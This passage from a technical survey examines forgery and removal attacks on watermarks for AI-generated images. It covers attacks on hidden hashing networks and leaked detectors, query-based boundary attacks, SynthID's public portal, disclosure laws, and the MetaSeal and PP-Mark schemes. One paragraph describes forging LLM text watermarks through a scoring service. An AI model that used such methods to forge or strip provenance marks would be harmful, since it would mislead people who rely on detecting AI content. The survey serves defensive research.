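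A defender could also look for signs of copying without a second secret, using the geometric distortion described in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*. Wang and colleagues tested two such detectors on forgeries made with the defender's own model. The first flagged at most 34% of reprompting forgeries, and wrongly flagged over 95% of genuine images after they were blurred. The second raised few false alarms but flagged at most 29% of reprompting forgeries and at most 2% of imprinting forgeries.

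### Attacks on the hashing network

To test what keeping *H* secret contributes, Wang and colleagues gave the forger more and more information about it. The forger first made a reprompting forgery, then used PGD to alter its pixels until one or more public encoders gave it nearly the same embedding as the source image. If the encoders that *H* uses also give the two images similar embeddings, *H* should give them similar hashes. In the strongest attack, the forger had *H* itself and adjusted the hash directly. The table shows how many of the 500 forgeries in each test the verifier accepted, for different limits on the change to each pixel.

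| What the forger attacked | 2 of 255 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public encoder that *H* does not use | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| One of *H*'s three encoders | At most 9.2% | 6.0–9.2% | 3.8–7.0% | 3.4–5.2% |
| All three encoders together | 60.2% | 57.6% | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| *H* itself | 82.6% | 64.2% | 40.8% | 25.2% |

Attacking the wrong encoder did not raise the share of forgeries that passed above the roughly 1.8% that passed without any attack on *H*. This is encouraging for the defender, because the wrong encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14, a close relative of the OpenCLIP model that *H* uses. Even guessing one encoder correctly helped little, presumably because the other two still detected the difference between the pictures.

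The last two rows compare forgers with and without the weights that the defender trained. A forger who knew the three encoders but had none of those weights succeeded 60.2% of the time with the smallest change. Having the weights raised the rate only to 82.6%. At 8 and 12 levels, the attack on the encoders did about 86% as well as the attack on *H*. The attack works without the weights because *H* computes its hash entirely from the three embeddings. If all three embeddings of the forged image are close to those of the source image, almost any network trained on top of them will give the two images similar hashes.

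Barni and colleagues tested a secret selection of public features, and it had the same weakness. The choice of encoders is therefore the most important secret in Tripwire-WM, and training the rest of *H* from a new random starting point would add little.

Unusually, larger changes made these attacks less successful, because they disturbed the copied watermark. The verifier could decode the serial number from 88.2% of the white-box forgeries at 2 levels, 71.8% at 4 and 48.2% at 8. When it could not, it classified the image as unwatermarked, whatever its hash. At every budget, *H* gave at least 99% of the white-box forgeries a hash close enough to the source's.

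The forger in these tests optimised only the hash or the embeddings and did not try to protect the watermark. Imprinting already adjusts a picture so that its recovered noise stays close to a target, and a forger could pursue both goals at once. The decline at larger budgets may therefore be due more to the attack than to the scheme. The tests also covered only MS-COCO prompts and the PRC watermark. The rates might be higher on SDP, where far more forgeries pass without any attack on *H*.

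### If the network leaks

Detection networks have leaked before. Apple's NeuralHash converts photographs into short hashes to recognise known images of child abuse. According to *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022), outsiders extracted its weights and published them. Researchers then used its gradients to evade detection and to make unrelated pictures produce the same hash, the equivalent of a forgery here. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) concluded that the network's feature extraction was not robust to such changes. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes how researchers similarly attacked PhotoDNA, an older proprietary hash, soon after it leaked. Apple designed NeuralHash to run on customers' devices, whereas *H* can stay on the verifier's own computers, so it should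 be harder to extract.

Replacing *H* after a leak would solve only part of the problem because each released image, unlike one identified by SPRINT, stores a hash that only the old network can check. The defender could use a new network for future images but would have to keep the old one to verify earlier images. A forger could then keep copying marks from those images and attacking the leaked network.

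Wang and colleagues therefore tested a further safeguard that might work even when the forger has *H*. The verifier purifies the image by adding a little noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. It then recomputes the hash and reports a forgery if more than 8 of the 128 bits have changed. Purification should preserve a genuine image's hash but stop a small change tuned to deceive *H* from working.

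Purification changed 2 bits of a genuine image's hash on average and never more than 16, even when the image had been blurred or compressed. It changed at least 19 bits in each of the 1,938 altered forgeries that had passed the other checks. With the 8-bit limit, the verifier accepted none of the altered forgeries at any budget. The purification test wrongly flagged 0.4% of unprocessed genuine images and at most 2% of genuine images processed in any one way.

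These results show only that purification stops attacks not designed to get past it. A forger with *H* could include the purification step in the optimisation and look for a change that gives the right hash both before and after purification. Similar defences for image classifiers have done badly against attackers who did this. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later evaluations found researchers had overestimated how much diffusion purification improves robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification defences as particularly vulnerable when the attacker computes gradients accurately. Wang and colleagues present the test as a heuristic outside the scheme's guarantees and leave adaptive attacks on it to future work.

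### Guessing the encoders

Wang and colleagues argue that a defender can keep the choice of encoders secret. Dozens of public encoders are suitable, and *H* can use any combination of them. A defender can also adapt an encoder privately or train a new one. They published their own choice only so that others could repeat the experiments, and they expect each defender to choose differently.

The number of public combinations is small by cryptographic standards. A defender who picks three encoders from a list of 30 has

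$$\binom{30}{3}=4{,}060$$

possibilities, or about 12 bits, compared with the 128 bits usual for a cryptographic key. Allowing any number of encoders from the list gives about a billion combinations, or 30 bits. A computer can go through either list, provided that it has some way of recognising the right answer.

An offline forger has no such way. The obvious test would be to read the hash stored in a marked image and see which candidate network reproduces it, but the secret pad makes the stored hash look random. Collecting more images doesn't help. Wang and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the released images from the model's unmarked images, and *H* plays no part in generating those. The forger can't use them to identify the encoders or to train a substitute, as attackers did with StegaStamp and Tree-Ring. (Cryptanalysts have since found weaknesses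 in the PRC at practical settings, but these concern the signs and leave the protection of the magnitudes intact.)

Guessing which encoders *H* uses is a poor strategy for a forger with only one submission. An encoder chosen at random from the 30 has a one-in-ten chance of being one that *H* uses. Even if attacks on the right encoders succeeded 9.2% of the time and attacks on the wrong ones 1.4%, the overall acceptance rate would be about 2.2%, hardly better than making no attempt to deceive *H*.

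A forger can avoid guessing by attacking all 30 encoders at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with their 32 copies of MagNet's autoencoders. If one change makes the forgery similar to the source image under every encoder, it works for all 4,060 combinations of three. Each step takes about ten times as much computation as an attack on three encoders, which is practical. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) already describes attacks on large, varied collections of public CLIP encoders, with an objective that doesn't depend on their architectures or embedding sizes.

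It is harder to satisfy 30 encoders with a change small enough to leave the watermark readable. If this took a change of 8 levels instead of 2, the white-box result suggests that at most roughly 40% of the forgeries could pass, unless the forger also protected the watermark. Wang and colleagues did not test such an ensemble, so we don't know how large a change it would need.

A privately trained encoder would give better protection, because the forger could not include it in the ensemble. Adapting a public encoder may help less, because the adapted version shares the original's pretraining, and shared pretraining helped attacks transfer between the detectors that Mamede and colleagues tested.

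Wang and colleagues also did not test a forger who trains a substitute for *H* by the published recipe. *SemBind* reports a similar test. Its developers trained five maskers on the same data from different random starting points and compared their codes for the same images. On average, each pair of maskers disagreed on 493 to 520 of the 1,024 bits, about as many as unrelated codes would. The developers concluded that an attacker cannot easily train a useful substitute.

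That conclusion doesn't follow, because a forger doesn't need to reproduce the defender's codes. If a second masker flipped every bit of the first one's codes, the two would never give an image the same code, but a forgery that matched the source image under one would also match it under the other. The five maskers also use the same DINOv2 embedding as input, so a change that makes a forgery's embedding match the source's should fool all of them. A proper test would alter forgeries to fool one masker and count how many the others accept.

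*SemBind* reports one attack on the picture itself, where the forger pastes a harmless image over the forgery. The code stayed far from the harmless image's code until the pasted image covered about 90% of the width and height, when little of the forgery was still visible. This forger used no gradients, so the result is little evidence about changes too small to see.

All these tests assume that the forger never sees a verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a public verifier would have to limit queries, but they do not measure how quickly a forger could learn *H* from the answers. There are 4,060 possible combinations, so a forger who could submit one forgery for each would probably find the right one, although many of the failures would alert the defender.

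## Verifiers that outsiders can query or must be shown

Most of the forgers described so far did not see the detector's verdicts. That is realistic when the detector runs inside one company, but a provider that wants the public to recognise its images has to answer queries about them. Each answer reveals something about the hidden network, and with enough answers a forger may not need a substitute for it.

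### How yes-or-no answers expose a boundary

In the late 1990s, electronics companies considered putting watermark detectors in consumer video players to prevent illegal copying. Anyone who bought a player could have tested the detector on whatever they liked. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz showed how to exploit this with what became known as the sensitivity attack.

Detectors of that period typically multiplied the image *x* by a secret pattern *w*, pixel by pixel, and accepted the image if the total *w*·*x* reached a threshold *τ*. The attacker degrades a marked image until the detector is about to change its answer, so that *w*·*x* ≈ *τ*. Raising pixel *i* by a small amount *t* then changes the total by *tw*ᵢ, and the detector's new answer shows whether *w*ᵢ is positive or negative. Repeating this for every pixel takes about *d* queries for an image with *d* pixel values. If the pattern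 consists only of +1s and −1s, the attacker then has the whole secret and can subtract it from marked images to remove the watermark or add it to unmarked ones to forge it.

Linnartz and Marten van Dijk calculated in 1998 that each answer from the detector leaks at most one bit of information about the watermark. They proposed reducing the leak by making it answer partly at random near its threshold.

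A neural detector has no single pattern to recover, but its boundary is nearly flat if one looks at a small enough piece of it. An attacker can work along it as follows:

1. Take one image that the detector accepts and one that it rejects, and query the blend halfway between them. Repeat with the half that contains the change of verdict. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance.
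2. At the boundary, add many small random changes *u*₁, …, *u*_B, one at a time. Record each answer as *a* = +1 or −1, and average the products *a*ₖ*u*ₖ. The average points roughly along the gradient of the hidden score.
3. Use this direction to move towards the desired picture while staying on the right side of the boundary, then repeat.

HopSkipJump, a standard attack on image classifiers, works this way. *SurFree* (2020), which presents a rival attack, points out that HopSkipJump closely resembles an older watermarking attack and that watermarking researchers had already developed all the main components.

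The cost of the second step depends on the number of pixel values. If the boundary is locally flat and the random changes all have the same length, the estimated gradient has an alignment with the true one of about

$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi d/(2B)}}.$$

For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, 1,000 queries give an alignment of 0.06, about 30,000 give 0.3, and about 400,000 give the 0.75 that the forger needed in the earlier worked example. These figures are for one point on the boundary, and the attacker has to repeat the estimate after each move.

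Attackers can save queries by searching fewer dimensions. If they consider only smooth changes defined on a grid of 32 by 32 points, *d* falls from 196,608 to 3,072, and 5,000 queries give an alignment of 0.71 with the part of the gradient in this smaller space. This works well only if the detector responds to smooth changes. Attackers can also use a substitute's gradient to choose which directions to try first.

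### Query attacks on learned detectors

Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, adapted HopSkipJump to remove image watermarks. Their attacker sees only whether the detector classifies an image as AI-generated. HopSkipJump normally starts from a random image that the detector does not flag, which may look nothing like the marked image. Jiang and colleagues instead start from the marked image after compression or another ordinary edit has destroyed the mark. They then move this edited copy back towards the marked image, and stop when the difference between the two begins to grow again.

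This attack never fails outright, because it keeps only images that the detector has already rejected. The number of queries varies, as does how much the final image differs from the original. Jiang and colleagues report that dozens of queries can be enough, far fewer than one would expect from the gradient calculation, because the starting image is already close to the goal.

They also tried an attack without queries, in which the attacker trains a substitute encoder and decoder. It had limited success because the substitute decoder and the real one read dissimilar messages from the same image. Later attackers needed dozens of substitutes to remove marks reliably without queries, so a few answers from the real detector could replace a great deal of training.

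More recent studies also concentrate on removal. In *LiBRA* (2026), the attacker doesn't know the key or decoder but can submit chosen images and receive a number for every message bit. The attacker can use these numbers to tell whether a change helped, even when the verdict stays the same. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) compares learned watermarks with an older hand-designed one, and one of its attackers sees only yes-or-no answers.

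The clearest demonstration of forgery involves text watermarks. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) describes a forger who writes harmful text with their own language model and can query a public detection service that returns confidence scores. At each step, the forger submits several possible next tokens and favours those that raise the score. A robust watermark makes this easier because the detector accepts text even if only some of its tokens carry the mark. The proposed defence adds random noise to the scores.

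Ko and Kim tested query-based forgery on images. Their forger made random changes to an image and compared the detector's scores to estimate which way to alter it, repeating this for up to 150 steps. The detector accepted 1% of the results on average, no more than the share of ordinary images it wrongly accepts. The changes also ruined the pictures, typically altering pixels by about 120 of 255 brightness levels. At the usual two queries per step, the longest attack used only about 300 queries, so we can infer little from this test about a forger who can make thousands.

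An image forger could reverse the attack by Jiang and colleagues by starting from a genuine marked image and moving it towards an unmarked photograph while the detector keeps accepting it. But the early results would look like a blend of the two pictures, and the forger might run out of queries before the marked image faded. A copied watermark is a better starting point. The forger could add an exaggerated copy to the photograph, check that the detector accepts the result, and use about ten queries to find the faintest version that still passes. We can't infer how many queries a full forgery needs from the published counts for removal, because the region of images a detector accepts is usually much smaller than the region it rejects.

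### Who can check for SynthID

Google has gradually opened its detector to the public. It gave journalists and other early testers access to a portal in 2025, and announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that anyone could check images through its chatbot. It later extended this to videos. In June 2026, Google's *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form* still restricted the portal to active journalists and verification professionals. Applicants had to use a work email address and, "for security reasons", link it to a Google account.

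That restriction ended in October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use the portal to check images, video and audio for marks added by Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Users can also check through Gemini, Search and Chrome. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that portal users must sign in, that daily limits apply, and that the terms forbid automated bulk checking. Google says people make a million verification requests a day across its services.

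For an image, the portal returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also indicates which segments carry the mark. Google warns in its FAQ that a negative answer does not rule out AI generation and that, in very rare cases, the detector responds to unmarked content, but neither warning covers deliberate forgery. Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file, but this holds only if forgeries are rare.

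The public can use the portal, but the image detector's weights stay on Google's computers. This fits Gowal and colleagues' aim of resisting attackers who don't have the weights. Google has been more open with text, publishing detection software for developers who watermark their own language models, each with their own key. According to Google's documentation, this detector can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain".

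Someone can also get a SynthID mark onto a genuine photograph without attacking the detector, by asking a participating AI tool for a barely visible edit. The portal would correctly report that AI had edited or generated the picture, which could be enough to discredit it. Secrecy cannot prevent this, so the portal would have to distinguish slight edits from wholly generated images.

### What the law requires

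California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of some generative AI systems to offer a free tool that lets users check whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or audio file. Users must be able to upload a file or supply a link, and to call the tool from other software through an API. The law applies to systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment moved its starting date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

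The tool must also return any information it finds about the file's origin, but not personal information about the user who made the file. The Act separately requires each file to carry a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, where this is technically feasible and reasonable. A yes-or-no answer therefore gives less information than the law is meant to provide, although a provider can supply the details from signed metadata instead of a watermark.

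The Act does not require a provider to publish the detector's weights. It also allows reasonable limits on access in response to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of the provider's generative system. It is less clear whether that exception covers a risk to the watermark alone. The requirement for an API is also hard to reconcile with a ban on bulk checks, since software can submit queries much faster than a person can. Google sells automated access separately. InfoQ (2026) describes an AI content detection API for businesses, which examines images for artefacts, noise patterns and other signs of AI generation.

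Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic outputs and make them detectable, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. The article does not expressly require providers to run a public detector, but a mark that only its maker can detect would be of little use to anyone else.

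The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content, from December 2025, asked providers to offer a free interface or a public detector that reports a confidence score. Such a score helps honest users judge doubtful cases, but forgers have used this kind of output against text watermarks.

### Limiting what the answers reveal

A provider that has to answer the public can still slow attackers by limiting how many queries each account can make. At ten queries a day, the 30,000 needed for a rough gradient would take one account more than eight years, or 30 days if split among 100 accounts. But a removal attack that needs 50 queries would take one account only five days. Daily limits therefore work much better against attackers who start with nothing than against those who already have an almost successful image.

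Coarse answers also slow an attacker down, although the HopSkipJump attack needs only a yes or no. An attacker can learn more from each upload if it returns several verdicts. A video detector that reports on 60 segments separately gives up to 60 verdicts per upload, so an attacker can get far more verdicts than the upload limit.

Adding randomness near the threshold, as Linnartz and van Dijk suggested, makes individual answers less reliable. If the detector draws new noise each time, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and average the answers. The provider can prevent this by deriving the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer. The attacker can still average over many slightly different images, and honest users whose images fall near the threshold also get less reliable verdicts.

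The provider can instead restrict access to trusted users, as Google did with its portal until October 2026. This keeps out most attackers, but also most of the people who might need to challenge a verdict. The provider can also watch for long runs of nearly identical uploads. Rijo reports that Google's portal keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. This could help detect such runs, although an attacker can spread queries over several days and accounts.

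Under all of these measures, the public still has to trust the provider, much as a court has to trust the owner of a private meta-classifier. Publishing the network would fix that but expose it to white-box attacks. Ko and Kim gave a forger full access to six image watermark detectors and let it change each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels. All six accepted every forgery, after an average of 2 to 22 gradient steps. The thresholds were lenient, with a false-positive rate of 1%, but most forgers could easily take more steps against a stricter one.

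### MetaSeal: a signed caption inside the picture

Digital signatures offer a way to publish the means of checking without also publishing the means of forging. The signer uses a private key and everyone else checks the result with a matching public key, which does not help them sign anything. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, hide such a signature inside an image:

1. A ready-made captioning network writes a short description of the picture.
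2. The owner signs the description with a private key, using the standard algorithm ECDSA. The signature is 512 bits long.
3. The owner encodes both the description and the signature as a QR code of 53 by 53 squares.
4. An invertible neural network, one that can run in either direction, hides the QR code in the picture.
5. The verifier runs the network backwards to recover the QR code, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the description. The verifier can also caption the picture again and compare the two descriptions.

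A verifier that counts matching bits can tolerate some errors, but a signature with one wrong bit is invalid. If each bit had an independent 1% chance of error, all 512 would be correct only 0.6% of the time. The QR code's error correction fixes these errors when the damage is mild. In tests on unaltered images, every signature passed.

#### What the signature does not cover

A forger without the private key cannot sign a new description. But the signature covers only the description, so the forger can reuse a genuine description and its signature. A verifier that checks only the signature will accept them in any picture where the forger can hide them. If the verifier also compares captions, the forger must use a picture that the captioning network describes in similar words, such as one of a different man giving a speech. Tripwire-WM's hashes have the same weakness.

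A forger needs the neural network to hide a copied QR code, so MetaSeal still relies on secret weights. Zhou and colleagues assume that the forger knows the algorithm but not the network's parameters, which would normally stay on a cloud service. Yet they also want any third party to be able to check an image. Because the same network hides and recovers the code, publishing it for verification would also let anyone hide copied codes. If the owner keeps it private, verifiers have the public key but must still query someone else's network to obtain the signature.

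Zhou and colleagues tested whether a forger could use a substitute network. They gave the forger all the training images and QR codes to train a second invertible network, which the forger then used to hide a copied code in a similar picture. The original network recovered an unreadable code. They attribute this to differences in the trained weights, because a code can be recovered only with the same weights used to hide it. In another test, blending a faint copy of the QR code directly into a picture also failed.

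Both results appear as examples without success rates. More importantly, the tests did not include a forger who adjusts the picture until the substitute, or several substitutes together, recovers the desired code. MagNet, too, looked secure until Carlini and Wagner attacked many copies at once. The tests also left out the preference model of Souček and colleagues, which might separate the hidden code from one picture and transfer it to another.

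#### Robustness and cost

MetaSeal tolerates much less editing than an ordinary watermark. Verification stayed reliable after slight blurring and after JPEG compression at quality settings above 84. It succeeded 97% of the time when random cropping removed 5% of the picture, and 83% of the time when cropping removed 25%. Regenerating the picture with a diffusion model destroyed the signature. More detailed captions would make copied signatures harder to reuse, but they need a denser QR code, which survived editing less well.

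The mark also typically changes the picture by about 5 brightness levels, more than most of the watermarks Zhou and colleagues compared it with. The method is fast enough to be practical. One graphics processor took 1.5 seconds to mark a batch of 16 images of 512 by 512 pixels and 0.2 seconds to check it.

### PP-Mark: a proof tied to exact pixels

PP-Mark, which Ko and Kim published in October 2026, attaches a cryptographic proof to an image whose starting noise carries a watermark. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The producer works as follows:

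1. Hash the prompt, model name, random seed and image size into a context code. Hash this together with a secret key *k* to get a binding code *b*, which the producer publishes.
2. Use *b* to choose 1,000 positions in the starting noise, and a sign *s*ᵢ and an ordinary random number *g*ᵢ for each. Set the noise there to

$$z_i=\frac{g_i+\alpha s_i}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}},\qquad \alpha=4.$$

3. Generate the image and hash its pixels.
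4. Record the 1,000 values in a Merkle tree, a structure that fixes a whole list of records with a single hash, called the root.
5. Hash the image hash, context code and root together. The result selects 32 of the 1,000 records.
6. Prove that *b* comes from the context code and a key that the producer knows, and that the 32 selected records contain the values that *b* prescribes. The finished proof is called a receipt.

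The verifier first runs the diffusion model backwards and measures how well the recovered noise matches the signs. This score can survive compression and cropping. To fully accept an image, the verifier also checks the receipt against the image's exact pixels.

PP-Mark has no public key in the ordinary sense. The verifier must already know that the binding code *b* belongs to the producer, and Ko and Kim's security theorem assumes this knowledge. Anyone can choose a key, publish their own *b* and make a valid receipt for it, so the producer needs a trusted way to publish its binding codes, such as signed metadata.

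#### Forgery with and without the receipt

Ko and Kim tested PP-Mark's score with the same white-box attack that had defeated the six other detectors. When the verifier checked only the score, 76% of forgeries passed with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11% with SDXL. None passed when it also required a receipt, because changing even one pixel changes the image hash, and the forger would need *k* to make a new receipt for the altered image.

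The 76% probably understates how easy it is to forge the score alone. Since *b* is public and determines the signs and random numbers, anyone with a compatible diffusion model can recreate the marked noise and generate a different picture from it without any optimisation. Ko and Kim's low acceptance rates for imprinting don't measure this, because those forgeries copied Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks, not PP-Mark's own.

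Their theorem limits an outsider's chance of obtaining a valid receipt to the chance of breaking the hash function or the proof system, plus a term for errors among the records. If *q* of the 1,000 records are wrong, the 32 selected ones miss them all with probability

$$\binom{1000-q}{32}\Big/\binom{1000}{32}.$$

This probability is 1.3% for 125 wrong records and less than one in four billion for 500. It applies to a single attempt, and Ko and Kim note that it doesn't cover someone who tries many images until the selection is favourable. An outsider gains little from doing so because they still lack *k*.

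A dishonest producer is more of a concern, because the proof checks the recorded noise but not whether the picture came from it. A producer with *k* could try different seeds until a pattern matched a genuine photograph, then record the correct values and issue a valid receipt. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this would take about 100 attempts. A stricter threshold would prevent such a simple search. The lowest score of any genuine image in the Stable Diffusion 2.1 tests was seven times the threshold, so the threshold could be raised for unaltered images.

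#### The price of public checking

PP-Mark's exact match stops forgers but also rejects honest copies. Saving an image again as a JPEG, as many websites do automatically, invalidates its receipt. The score alone still recognised 94% of images after heavy JPEG compression. It recognised 87% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 74% with SDXL after a quarter of the image was removed and the result resized. But in those cases the verifier is relying on the score, which anyone can forge.

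The receipt must also be sent with the image, and at 2.81 megabytes it is more than three times the uncompressed size of a 512 by 512 colour image. Ko and Kim estimate that issuing a receipt takes 17 seconds and checking it takes about 4, while computing the score takes less than a second. They consider this acceptable for archives and legal evidence but burdensome for every upload to a busy service.

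An ordinary signature on the image hash would be simpler, and they acknowledge that it is preferable when the verifier trusts the signer and only needs to know that the pixels are unchanged. Their receipt is meant to add evidence that the producer embedded the watermark, but a producer willing to search for a chance match could undermine that evidence.

A secret classifier needs only the picture and can recognise it after substantial editing. MetaSeal and PP-Mark allow public checking, but MetaSeal tolerates far less editing and PP-Mark's receipt tolerates none. An advantage of PP-Mark is that its secret is a short key instead of a network, so after a leak the producer can switch to a new key and publish a list of revoked ones. But revoking a leaked key also invalidates every genuine receipt made with it, so Ko and Kim recommend changing keys regularly.

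## A theorem on attacks that fool every efficient defender

Each experiment so far tested a few attacks on a few networks, so the results can't rule out stronger attacks or more robust networks. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch and colleagues instead consider every attacker and every defender with a given amount of computing power. They prove that every learnable task has at least one of a watermark, a defence against deceptive inputs, or an attack that fools every efficient defender. If recognising a watermark were a task with such an attack, hiding the verification model's weights would not prevent forgery.

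### Three games between Alice and Bob

A task consists of a source of inputs and a rule that gives each input its correct label. Alice and Bob can both draw labelled examples, but neither knows the rule. In each game Alice sends a batch of queries, and Bob or his classifier labels them. Alice and Bob each have a time limit. The error rate that a good classifier may have on ordinary inputs is ε.

A watermark here means a mark in a classifier, not a pattern in an image. Alice trains a classifier and prepares queries meant to expose anyone who steals it. Bob, the suspected thief, receives both and may use the classifier however he likes. The scheme needs four properties:

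- Correctness: the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most ε.
- Unremovability: whatever Bob does within his time limit, he gets more than a 2ε share of the queries wrong. These errors give him away.
- Undetectability: within the same limit, Bob cannot tell the queries from ordinary inputs, so he cannot treat them differently.
- Uniqueness: someone with as much time as Alice can answer the queries with an error rate of at most 2ε. This is meant to ensure that independently trained models do not trigger verification.

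Formally, uniqueness requires only that one honest method passes. A company falsely accused of theft would need the stronger guarantee that its own independently trained model passes. Uniqueness also means Bob must have less time than Alice, since otherwise he could use the honest method himself.

In the defence game, Bob trains a classifier and gives it to Alice, who looks for queries that it gets wrong. Bob can raise an alarm when he sees the queries. His classifier must be accurate on ordinary inputs (correctness), and he must rarely raise the alarm for them (completeness). For any batch of queries that Alice can prepare in time, either the classifier's error rate is at most 7ε or Bob raises the alarm (soundness).

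In a transferable attack, Alice sends queries without seeing a model. Every Bob who runs within the time limit must answer more than a 2ε fraction of them incorrectly (transferability), and no such Bob can tell them from ordinary inputs (undetectability). This requirement is much stronger than the transfer that experiments measure between trained networks, because the queries must fool every possible network of limited size.

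### Why one of the three must exist

The proof uses a game between Alice, who plants watermarks, and Bob, who tries to remove them. Alice submits a classifier and queries. Bob receives either her queries or ordinary inputs, with equal probability, and can answer them and raise an alarm. If he receives Alice's queries, he wins by answering well or raising the alarm. If he receives ordinary inputs, he wins by answering well without raising it. He also wins if Alice's classifier is inaccurate.

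Each player can choose any program up to size *s* (strictly, any circuit with at most *s* logic gates). There are finitely many such programs, so each player has a best way to choose among them at random. Lipton and Young proved that choosing at random from a list of about *s* log *s* programs is almost as good. A single program containing the whole list has size roughly *s*², so the winner needs about *s*² resources to be guaranteed to beat opponents limited to size *s*.

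If Bob wins at least 19/24 of the time, he can build a defence. He publishes an ordinary classifier and runs his winning strategy on every batch he receives. He raises the alarm if the strategy does, or if its answers differ from the classifier's on more than a fraction 3ε of the queries.

If Bob wins less often, Alice has queries that smaller opponents can't reliably answer or detect. She can use these queries as a watermark if someone with her resources can answer them, but if nobody can, she can discard the classifier and use them as a transferable attack.

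The formal guarantees are weak. The defence may raise a false alarm for up to 46% of ordinary batches and miss up to 46% of attacks, while the transferable attack may succeed only one time in eight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a defender who can perform 10¹² operations is also protected only against attackers limited to a million, and a forger who can repeat the defender's training can perform far more.

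*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) later showed that the watermark is unnecessary as a third possibility, because with a quadratic gap in resources, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence. In one version of the result, the attack makes every smaller defender wrong at least 10% of the time and changes how often the defender raises the alarm by less than one percentage point. Otherwise, there is a defence that limits errors to 25% unless the attack changes the alarm rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. A defender might need hundreds of millions of inputs to notice such a small change.

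The result does not hold for every task that, like writing text, has many valid answers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed such a task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. This exception does not apply to a verifier that decides whether an input is marked, because each input has only one correct answer.

### An attack built from encryption

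To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues built a task using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the secret key can read it.

The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. Half the examples give a point and its label unencrypted. In the other half, both are encrypted, and neither Alice nor Bob has the secret key. Bob can estimate the line from the unencrypted examples. When he receives an encrypted point, he runs his classifier on it without decrypting it and returns an encrypted label. He needs about 1/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε.

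Alice attacks as follows:

1. Estimate the line from the open examples.
2. Choose points very close to it, where a small error in Bob's estimate will give the wrong label.
3. Encrypt these points with the public key.
4. Mix them with about as many ordinary open points and send them all to Bob.

Suppose ε is 1% and Bob has time for about 1/ε² = 10,000 steps. In the simplified version of the proof, his error rate on ordinary points is then at least 10ε², or 0.1%. Alice takes her encrypted points from about 1% of the circle around the line, where all of Bob's mistakes lie, so he gets about 10% of them wrong. Since only half the queries are encrypted, his overall error rate is 5%, above the 2% needed for a successful attack. (Secure encryption would require a much smaller ε, so these numbers only illustrate the proportions.)

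Alice needs both kinds of example. Without open ones, she could learn the line only in encrypted form and would not know which points to choose. If there were no encrypted ones, Bob would see that her points were suspiciously close to the line.

The attack works against every efficient Bob because it depends only on how many examples he has time to use and on his inability to break the encryption. Alice never looks at his classifier, so he gains nothing by hiding its weights, retraining it or changing its architecture. However, "fooling" him only means raising his error rate from well under 1% to 5%. Each label also has many possible encryptions, so this task has many valid answers and falls outside the main theorem.

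Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss solved both problems using ordinary public-key encryption. In their task, every natural input consists of a public key, a readable bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier can label natural inputs correctly by copying the readable bit. The attacker chooses the two bits independently, so they differ half the time. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can detect the mismatch or guess the encrypted bit much better than chance.

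This version applies directly to forgery. Let 1 mean "marked" and 0 "unmarked". A forger puts a readable 1 next to an encrypted 0. An efficient verifier without the secret key has to accept this about as often as a genuine marked input, because telling the two apart would break the encryption. Keeping the verifier's weights secret does not help on this task, but giving it the task's short secret key protects it completely, because it can then decrypt the bit and reject the forgery.

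The same trick can add a transferable attack to any classification task. The designer attaches an encrypted 0 to every natural input and makes the correct label flip if the attachment is an encrypted 1. But the attack targets the attachment, so it doesn't show whether the original task was vulnerable.

Głuch and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that a transferable attack always requires some cryptographic hardness. Ordinary queries and Alice's queries are both easy to generate, and no efficient program can tell them apart. Yet the two kinds must be very different, because someone who knew the correct labels could see that a good classifier fails only on Alice's. Two sources of queries with these properties are enough to build a pseudorandom generator, a basic component of encryption.

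### Simple tasks with defences and watermarks

Defences exist when the possible classifiers are simple enough. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures the complexity of a set of classifiers as the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Lines through the centre of a circle have VC dimension two, because they can label some pair of points in all four ways but no three points in all eight.

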